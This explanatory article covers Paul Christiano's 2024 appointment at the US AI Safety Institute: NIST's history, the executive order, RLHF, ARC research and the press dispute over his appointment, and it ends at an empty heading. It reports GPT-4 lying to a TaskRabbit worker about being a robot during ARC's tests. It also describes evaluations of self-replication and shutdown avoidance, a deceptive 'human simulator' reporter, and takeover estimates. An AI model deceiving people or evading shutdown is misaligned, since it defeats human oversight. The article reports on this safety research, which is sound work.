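# Paul Christiano's 2024 appointment as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute

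## The standards agency and its new AI institute, to early 2024

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. On 16 April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST posted the announcement as *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano joined a institute whose director, Elizabeth Kelly, had held that post since February. A month before the announcement, anonymous sources had told a reporter that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the choice of Christiano. Much of the argument over the appointment was about what kind of organization NIST is.

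### A laboratory that does not regulate

According to NIST's own history (2009), Congress founded the agency in 1901 because American industry had "a second-rate measurement infrastructure", behind those of Britain and Germany. NIST is now part of the Commerce Department and still does mostly laboratory work. For example, according to Blatt (2023), in *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission*, it time-stamps financial transactions, calibrates the instruments that keep radiation treatments accurate, and makes tens of thousands of standard reference materials each year. These are samples of substances such as infant formula that NIST's chemists have measured carefully enough for other laboratories to use them to check their own equipment.

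NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory federal agency" and does not fine companies or license their products. It publishes technical reports and measurement standards in peer-reviewed journals, and companies and other agencies use the results because they trust them. NIST therefore depends on its reputation for impartiality, and its official list of values includes independence and objectivity. In 2017 it reported a workforce of about 3,400, plus 2,700 associates from universities, industry and other agencies.

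Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that NIST was "sort of the adults in the room" on AI standards, and that its people were federal employees who do not come and go with each president. The latter is true of the career staff but less true of the institute's leadership, which the Commerce Secretary announced personally and whose first director came straight from the White House.

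### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST was working on AI well before the institute existed. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told it to write a framework for managing AI risks, one of several such mandates that the agency lists in *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. NIST published the framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023.

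NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework in its usual way. Staff issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, took public comments on a concept paper and two successive drafts, and met many small groups. The framework is voluntary. It offers organisations four kinds of activity: govern (settle who is responsible), map (work out where and how a system will be used), measure, and manage. It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it works accurately and dependably; it is safe; it withstands attacks and faults; its makers are open about it and accountable for it; people can understand how it reaches its results; it protects privacy; and it treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check.

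NIST defined risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, and allowed that AI risks may be long-term or short-term, likely or unlikely, confined to one place or spread through a whole system. But the harms that get most attention in the opening chapters are familiar ones: threats to civil liberties, unequal outcomes for different groups, and people trusting a system because they assume that a machine must be objective. Bias has its own heading among the seven characteristics, while the possible loss of human control over a very capable system would have to be covered under "safe".

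NIST's AI Risk Management Framework acknowledged a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. Developers can game a metric, laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use, and there is often no good human baseline to compare a system with. The framework also cautioned that being unable to measure an AI risk properly does not show whether the risk is high or low. NIST left companies, industries and lawmakers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

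### What the executive order asked for

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave instructions on AI to the whole federal government. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. NIST had a large share of the work, most of it due within 270 days.

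A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology improves. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, often run before release. One evaluation might check whether a model can find flaws in software, and another whether it treats job applicants differently by race. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail.

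The table lists the main testing and security tasks, along with those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The tasks come from the order as printed in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the calendar dates come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Timeline*.

| Task | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
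| Add companion guides on generative AI to the risk framework and to NIST's framework for secure software | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| Start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| Write guidelines for red-teaming, and help provide test environments | NIST, with the Energy Department and others | 26 July 2024 |
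| Begin work with industry on standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | NIST | 27 April 2024 |
| Evaluate whether AI could help people develop or produce CBRN weapons | Department of Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 |
| Plan and develop tools to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and other hazards | Energy Department | 26 July 2024 |

The central CBRN questions went to other departments. NIST had the narrower job of working on biosecurity benchmarks and DNA screening, which is meant to stop someone from ordering the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen by post. NIST moved fairly quickly on the screening. By 16 February 2024, it had announced a cooperative agreement with a nonprofit research consortium to develop safety tools for synthetic biology, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same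 page lists duties unrelated to weapons, such as a report on labelling AI-made content and preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and guidelines on a technique for protecting personal data.

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to make companies report to the government on their "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such risks are helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until Commerce settled on a better definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to hand over the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". They didn't have to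 pass any test, but NIST, which usually wrote voluntary guidance, now had to write guidance for a compulsory report, on a subject where it had found no agreed methods of measurement nine months earlier.

### The institute and its money

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, while visiting London for the first global AI Safety Summit. This was two days after Biden issued his instructions to NIST on testing and security, which do not mention an institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". Britain announced its own AI safety institute a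 day after Harris spoke. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that until then only companies had tested their new models, TIME reported.

On 2 November NIST (2023) invited outside organisations to contribute expertise through a consortium, a "core element" of the institute. The agency usually worked this way, but to evaluate the most advanced models the government would need people who knew how to do it, and in 2023 many of them worked at AI companies or a few small nonprofits. Hiring was already a weak point for NIST. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the agency could better plan its future workforce and better track whether its special hiring and pay powers were working.

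The institute also had no money at first. Chowdhury called it an "unfunded mandate" and compared it with its British counterpart, which Chowdhury said had $100 million. NIST had asked for $5 million for AI research in fiscal year 2024. In April 2023 Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute would want to test, had urged Congress to give NIST $15 million for its AI work. In January 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked for an additional $10 million to launch the institute.

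In March the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced "up to $10 million" for the institute, the amount requested, and called it a down payment, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* reports that the sum came out of NIST's existing appropriation rather than being additional money, and that a Democratic staff member of the House Science Committee warned that other research at the agency could lose funding as a result. NIST's total budget had dropped by nearly 12 percent, to $1.46 billion, so the institute had at most about 0.7 percent of it.

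The headline cut can mislead, because about $300 million of that total was earmarked for projects outside NIST. *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget* (Ambrose, 2024) excludes the earmarks and reports a fall of 8 percent, to $1.16 billion. Programme funding in the account that pays for AI research, among other things, fell from $890 million to $857 million. The Democratic staff member said this was the account's first cut ever, while a Republican Senate aide noted that it was still above its level two years earlier. Congress also cut the budget for construction and repairs by a third.

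That last cut mattered because NIST's buildings were already in poor condition. In February 2023 a National Academies committee had reported that 63 percent of the agency's research facilities fell short of the Commerce Department's own standard for acceptable condition. Technical staff were losing between 10 and 40 percent of their productivity to workarounds and do-it-yourself repairs. In one laboratory, according to Blatt, staff installed home humidifiers to finish a delayed batch of radiation sensors. Leaks and floods had permanently damaged an instrument that helped to redefine measurements of mass in 2019. The committee endorsed a repair plan that would need an extra $300 million to $400 million a year for twelve years. NIST had sponsored the study and had an interest in its findings, but this sort of damage is easy to verify. In March 2024, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's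 summary of a Washington Post report, current and former employees described similar problems, along with black mold and repeated blackouts. Some of the scientists who had put up with these conditions for years probably minded seeing a new institute get Washington's full attention, whoever led it.

### The first leaders

Raimondo named the institute's first two leaders on 7 February 2024, in the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, was a lawyer by training who had advised Biden on economic policy and helped shape the domestic parts of the executive order. Kelly was to manage the institute and coordinate with the rest of the government, and said the first priority was the tasks the order had assigned to NIST.

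In February 2024, the institute's chief technology officer was Elham Tabassi, a senior research scientist at NIST who had led the development of the AI Risk Management Framework. Tabassi was to run the institute's main technical programmes, including evaluations of large language models. NIST's staff therefore already knew the institute's senior scientist and were familiar with the kind of work Tabassi had done.

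### Two views of what AI safety is for

Alignment research, Christiano's field, starts from the worry that training may not produce the behaviour people wanted. A model trained to give answers that people rate highly may learn to give answers that only sound right, which is hardest to spot when people cannot check the work themselves. Researchers in the field expect this problem to become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

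Many people came to this worry through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its members support causes such as global health and animal welfare, and some give priority to risks from AI. Longtermism, a view common among those who do, holds that the effects of our actions on the far future deserve great moral weight. On this view, if the future could hold far more people than are alive now, even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction matters a great deal. Concern about AI doesn't require longtermism, since someone who expects dangerous systems within ten years can fear for people already alive.

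People who prioritize catastrophic risk argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could help someone kill very large numbers of people, or could escape human control, and that neither could be undone. They think testing can't wait for clear evidence of these dangers, because the first clear case might be the catastrophe itself. Others prioritize harms that have already occurred, such as fraud, fabricated sexual images, and discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. They regard forecasts of catastrophe as speculative, and some suspect that such forecasts benefit AI companies by drawing attention away from products already on sale. The two sides disagree about how much weight to give forecasts compared with observed harms, and about who should get limited money and staff. Many researchers take both sets of risks seriously, and Biden's order covered both.

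In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, chiefly to complain about its planned research partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank that VentureBeat described as tied to effective altruism. They also criticized AI safety research in general, writing that its findings were "often self-referential" and that the field disagreed about its own "scope, taxonomies, and definitions". Such disagreement was a problem for NIST, which usually consulted experts until they more or less agreed.

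## Paul Christiano's work before government, 2017 to early 2024

Christiano belonged to a field that the House committee leaders had criticized for failing to agree on its own definitions, but he became known for a fairly conventional machine-learning experiment with published numerical results. He studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, and went to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he led alignment research there until 2021. Supporters of his 2024 appointment could cite this research and the model testing that followed it, while critics could cite a few sentences from an April 2023 podcast and his connections to effective altruism.

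### Learning from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. This works well when someone can write down the reward, as in a video game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where this is much harder. A programmer can write a rough approximation of the goal, but the system may then score highly by doing something nobody wanted. Having a person score every action is impractical because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

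The paper's method is an early form of what researchers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses a fairly small number of human judgments to train a second system, the reward model, which then does the scoring. Three processes run side by side:

1. The system acts in its environment and adjusts its behaviour to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
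3. The software refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Write $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model assigns at moment $t$, when the system observes $o_t$ and does $a_t$, and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

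Each sum is the total reward over one clip, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if the first clip is ahead by one point, and about 88 percent if it is ahead by two. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, the researchers also assumed a 10 percent chance that any answer was random.

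They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, hiding each task's existing reward function from the system. With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight. A typical comparison took a person three to five seconds, so 700 took an hour or less. The results with human feedback came from a single run per task, and one of the researchers did the comparing for two of the tasks. On Atari games, the system matched ordinary reinforcement learning only some of the time, even with 5,500 comparisons, and with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q*bert.

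In their best-known demonstration, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons, again in less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

They also found that when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless identical rallies. To fix this, they kept asking people for comparisons as the behaviour changed.

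Christiano later co-authored two papers that applied the method to language models: Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). With a language model, people compare two written answers to the same request instead of two video clips. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and other companies used versions of the method for their own chatbots. The method made the models far more useful as products, so a safety technique also helped start a commercial race. A 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*, covered whether Christiano regretted "inventing RLHF".

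Christiano and colleagues cited work similar to their reinforcement learning from human feedback going back to at least 2009, and described their contribution as making the approach work with modern deep learning on much harder tasks. Saying that he invented the technique is therefore too strong. NIST's official biography, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), more accurately states that he "pioneered work on" it.

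### The Alignment Research Center

RLHF rewards whatever people prefer, so it depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. Christiano's next project dealt with cases where they can't. In 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Bove (2023) reports in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* that Christiano wanted to "work on more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment" and wrote that OpenAI "isn't the best" place for that.

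ARC's first technical report was *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating many locks and machines, with plans too complicated for people to follow. For each plan, the AI predicts what the security camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Suppose that under one plan the diamond stays safe, while under another a thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture, so that the footage is the same in both cases. But to predict the false picture correctly, the AI must have worked out somewhere in its calculations that the camera would no longer show the real room. The report is about how to get that information out of the AI.

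An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions, and train it on simple cases where people are sure of the right answer. This may not make it answer honestly in harder cases, because two very different reporters would both do perfectly in training. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out about the room into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. They agree whenever people can see what is going on, but when the camera shows a false picture, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

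Installing more cameras might help for a while. But Christiano and his colleagues doubted that it would work against very capable systems, and they disliked the idea of having to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, and looked for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. The breaker only has to show that the situation is possible, not that it is likely.

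ARC also ran a contest for outside proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, one strategy that earned an honourable mention was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what has really happened. The human simulator can't give such answers when two different events produce the same footage. Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, at least towards understanding why the problem is hard, but it was still open when he joined the government. This research relied on thought experiments and included few measurements. A separate team at ARC was testing real models.

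### Testing GPT-4 before release

OpenAI gave the team, ARC Evals, early access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023 as its most capable model. ARC Evals also tested Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The team wanted to know whether a model could survive and spread without human help by making money, using it to rent computing power, and installing copies of itself on new machines. A system that could do all this might be very hard to shut down.

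The researchers had GPT-4 attempt parts of this problem under supervision. They faked the results of steps that would have been illegal or dangerous. For example, they told the model that it had stolen someone's identity and watched what it did next. They also let it interact with some people who didn't know they were talking to a machine. In a now-famous episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with small jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" in reasoning that the worker could not see, then claimed to have a vision impairment.

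According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring a worker. One of them also copied the model's messages into the chat by hand. The deception was GPT-4's own, but many people who heard this story wrongly thought the model had come up with the whole scheme.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that in preliminary tests the model was "ineffective" at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The tests had limits. ARC could use several versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, meaning train them further for the tasks, and the version OpenAI released was better at solving problems than the ones ARC had tested. ARC Evals later compared the launch version with an early one. In its first public report, which the team summarised in *ARC Evals new report*, the launch version completed three more tasks. The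 team still thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get GPT-4 or Claude close to the danger threshold without fine-tuning, but added that better prompts and supporting software could make the same model noticeably more capable.

Beth Barnes wrote the team's public account of the GPT-4 tests. She also said that current systems were not yet capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly. Christiano launched the testing work and then advised the team, which in late 2023 was becoming an independent nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR's short biography of Christiano lists him as a former board member and technical adviser. He also pushed for AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, in which a company decides in advance what precautions it will take if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities.

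ARC's testing of a frontier model before its release was probably the part of Christiano's record most relevant to the AI Safety Institute, since very few people outside the companies had done such testing. It also raised the most obvious question about independence, because the model came from Christiano's former employer, which set the terms of the testing.

### The 2023 forecasts

In April 2023 Christiano appeared on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. The hosts asked how likely he thought a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects very capable AI to kill everyone. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023) gives the fullest account of Christiano's answer. He put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. He expected a slower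 change than Yudkowsky did, taking something like a year, during which many different disasters might "feel like AI problems" because they would come so soon after the technology. Overall, he said, you might be getting "more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

Christiano gave two numbers for two different things. Co-host David Hoffman used only the 10 to 20 percent figure when he promoted the episode in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*.

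Some listeners misread the figures, and within days Christiano published a longer list, *My views on "doom"*, on the forum LessWrong. The table gives his estimates as reproduced in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. "Powerful AI" here means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% for systems that humans build; 7% for later systems that AI builds |
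| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly "messed up" its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | the 22% for takeover; the 9% for deaths from other causes; 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The last estimate, 46%, is the closest to the podcast's "50/50". More than half of it, 26 percentage points, covers futures in which most people are still alive. On these numbers, a takeover would leave most people alive about half the time.

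Christiano told readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that on different days he might answer 33, 50 or 66 percent to the same question. Only his 15 percent estimate for a takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his research, and he advised readers not to defer to him on the others. In the comments on the post, he guessed that this estimate would be about 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. He also had little sympathy for anyone confident about the danger in either direction.

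These numbers were not extreme among people who worried about AI. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano at 10 to 20 percent, below the roughly 30 percent it gave for the average person working on alignment and far below Yudkowsky's 90 percent or more. In a survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave 5 to 10 percent.

Press coverage mostly repeated his highest estimate. Business Insider's headline gave a 50 percent chance that AI development could end in "doom", though the article quoted both figures. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* repeated the 50 percent and called Christiano one of ChatGPT's creators, which overstates his role, since he had left OpenAI more than a year before the chatbot's release. In March 2024, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that he predicted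 a "50/50" chance of AI "wiping out humanity". Ars Technica used the "doom" wording again that April, and Slashdot quoted the passage under the headline *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which wrongly says he would run the institute.

The Daily Beast's version is false. Christiano put the chance that most people would die at 20 percent, and he gave no figure there for everyone dying. "A 50 percent chance of doom" is very close to what he said, but it leaves out his "maybe" and the condition that human-level AI has arrived, and most readers would take "doom" to mean extinction. Critics could still object to the accurate version, because a one in five chance that most people die is an extraordinary thing to expect, and Christiano himself said the estimate didn't come from a calibrated model.

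### Ties to effective altruism

Christiano had close institutional ties to effective altruism. When Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him that December, Christiano was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre where philosophers developed much of longtermism. According to *Paul Christiano*, a page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, and a board member of Ought, an AI nonprofit. He was also a trustee connected with Anthropic, a role he gave up when he entered government.

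Open Philanthropy also funded ARC. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* puts this support at over $260,000 as of July 2022, and further money brought the total for that year to about $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, commented on drafts of the report about the diamond and the vault. People who worried that Christiano would listen to this community more than to others could cite these connections.

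Those connections are a poor guide to what he believed. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and probably the best-known advocate of longtermism, was at 3 percent on Astral Codex Ten's list, while Karnofsky was at 50 percent on a related question. *Why AI risk might be solved* summarises an earlier interview in which Christiano's reasoning started from optimism. He argued that few things can each cut the value of the future by a tenth, and that developers will obviously try to build AI that does what they want. He then looked for reasons to be less hopeful, one of which was that people may be unable to tell a well-meaning system from a hostile one that behaves well until it has the chance to do otherwise.

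Someone could accept or reject this argument without any opinion on effective altruism, but longtermism may have influenced which outcomes Christiano chose to count. The 46 percent figure includes both permanent dystopia and mass death as ways of losing the future, a natural grouping for someone who cares about the very long run.

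## The reported staff objections of March 2024

Christiano's connections to effective altruism drew attention at NIST partly because of an earlier grant dispute. In late 2023 members of Congress learned that NIST planned to fund outside AI safety research without an open competition, and Politico reported that one intended recipient was RAND, whose chief executive is a prominent effective altruist. When a reporter heard a few months later that the institute was about to hire Christiano, people in Washington were already arguing about whether NIST favored the movement.

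### The RAND grant

On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed the executive order, NIST personnel told staff of the House Science Committee that the agency planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, described the briefing in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) and said there had been no apparent competition, public posting or notice of a funding opportunity. NIST didn't mention the plan at its public listening session about the institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff again on 11 December.

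Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, joined four subcommittee leaders in writing to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on 14 December. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the six signers, three from each party. They applauded NIST's work on AI but complained that outside safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023), they worried about paying for research that used invalid evaluation methods or that nobody outside a company could inspect. They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award the money.

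The lawmakers did not name RAND in the letter. Politico got the name from two anonymous people, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major tech company. The letter's footnotes lend their account some support by listing a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the two groups, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. NIST said it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions.

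A grant to RAND without competition would have looked bad. Open Philanthropy, which also funded Christiano's research center, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had just joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. RAND staff had also helped with the executive order that gave NIST its new testing duties, though accounts differ on how much. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND personnel supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section containing those duties. A RAND spokesperson had described initial recommendations for some provisions.

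NIST apparently never made the grant. No announcement of a NIST award to RAND for this work has been found. NIST says it later awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint center on testing AI, but nothing connects that award to the 2023 plan.

The policy professional who talked to Politico also made an argument that came up again in March. This person said that the House committee cared about measurement science and that people worried about existential risk had "no benchmarks that they're using". Rumman Chowdhury, who praised NIST two months later as the adults in the room, warned in an email about "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language". Chowdhury's point was that whoever decides what to measure also decides, to a large extent, which harms count. Both comments were about a research community rather than any one person's work.

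### Effective altruism in the Washington press

Politico had been reporting on this community since autumn 2023. Its October story *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. One fellow worked for the House Science Committee, which wrote to NIST two months after the story. A committee spokesperson said the fellow worked under the direction of policy staff.

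Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the fellows might help write laws governing those companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In a 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy had written that the program would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it did not expect any particular worldview.

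The debate grew harsher after the letter. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration", and another, Nancy Connell of Rutgers, called the movement a cult. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, said that people who accused it of distracting from present harms were "full of it". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave a more useful answer. He said critics had derided the group's work on pandemics as speculative until COVID arrived, and that data about catastrophes will always be scarce because they haven't happened yet. This is a fair argument for paying attention to such risks, but it doesn't give a standards agency a way to measure them.

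Two of the biosecurity researchers in that story asked for anonymity because groups linked to effective altruism funded the researchers' organizations. Critics of the movement therefore often spoke to reporters anonymously, understandably, but readers could not check who they were.

VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeated Politico's findings about RAND. VentureBeat's March report on Christiano referred to this coverage and to the letter from Congress. Unlike the Horizon fellows, who were paid by an outside nonprofit, Christiano would work for the government and under its ethics rules.

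### What VentureBeat reported

VentureBeat published its report in early March 2024, on the day that Senator Schumer announced funding for the institute. The headline, preserved in techopslabs' *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of 'effective altruist' AI researcher* (2024), described a staff revolt. The summary below it described staff as considering quitting, while the article's first sentence reported that they "have threatened to resign". Considering quitting is quite different from threatening to resign, since many people consider it without telling their boss.

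For the resignation threats, VentureBeat cited "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", all anonymous. It didn't report how many people had made threats, and its wording would be accurate if only two scientists had. It also didn't report whom the staff had told, whether anyone had put anything in writing, or which part of NIST they worked in. Most of NIST's employees worked in laboratories that had nothing to do with AI.

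Only one of the sources said that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process "without anyone knowing until today". Somebody had to process the hire, so this presumably means that ordinary staff hadn't heard. If so, VentureBeat published its report the day staff found out, and any threats to resign were at most a few hours old. People say things in the first hours after bad news that they don't act on later. The executive order had given NIST a long list of tasks due by July, which was an innocent reason to hire quickly, though not to keep the hire secret from colleagues.

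VentureBeat's source for the claim that Raimondo chose Christiano is even less clear. It reported only that the appointment "was said to come directly from" her. Later evidence nevertheless supports the claim fairly well. Raimondo announced the appointment in April and, according to Ars Technica, said of the institute's new leaders that "we've selected these individuals". A cabinet secretary might say that about any appointment, so her words don't prove that the idea was hers, but they fit a choice made in the department better than one made by NIST's scientists. Such a choice would not be improper, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department and Raimondo had already named the institute's first two leaders.

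The most serious allegation has the weakest sourcing. VentureBeat wrote that the appointment had "sparked outrage among NIST employees", who worried that Christiano's links to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's "objectivity and integrity". It cited no specific source and quoted no employee, even anonymously, so readers can't tell what the staff expected to go wrong. Staff might have feared that he would steer grants to friends, neglect tests for bias, or publish numbers that the evidence didn't support. A conflict-of-interest rule could address the first concern but not the other two.

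The report also gave no example of biased work by Christiano and did not discuss his research at all. It described him as "known for his ties" to effective altruism, which is odd given that most people in machine learning knew him for RLHF. VentureBeat also wrote that "many say" the movement had become "cult-like", again without naming anyone, and brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who had been one of the movement's largest donors. This part of the article can fairly be called guilt by association. Still, an appointee's associations can damage an agency's reputation for impartiality even if the appointee is entirely fair. The economist Eli Dourado made this narrower argument under his own name, writing that NIST "has a reputation as a non-ideological agency" and that the appointment undermined it "for better or for worse".

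Other outlets changed the story. VentureBeat had reported an objection to Christiano's associations and hadn't mentioned his forecasts of doom. The following week, The Daily Beast wrote of "a mutiny brewing", stated as fact that Raimondo was responsible for "fast-tracking" Christiano, and said that his forecasts had contributed to the controversy. Ars Technica also wrote that the staff seemed to object to his "doomer" views. Neither article cited a new source inside NIST. There is no evidence that NIST's staff gave the forecasts as a reason, though they would be a better reason to object, because they are at least Christiano's own words.

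VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment. The article still ends with a promise to update it if they reply.

### Kaushik's comments and the revised article

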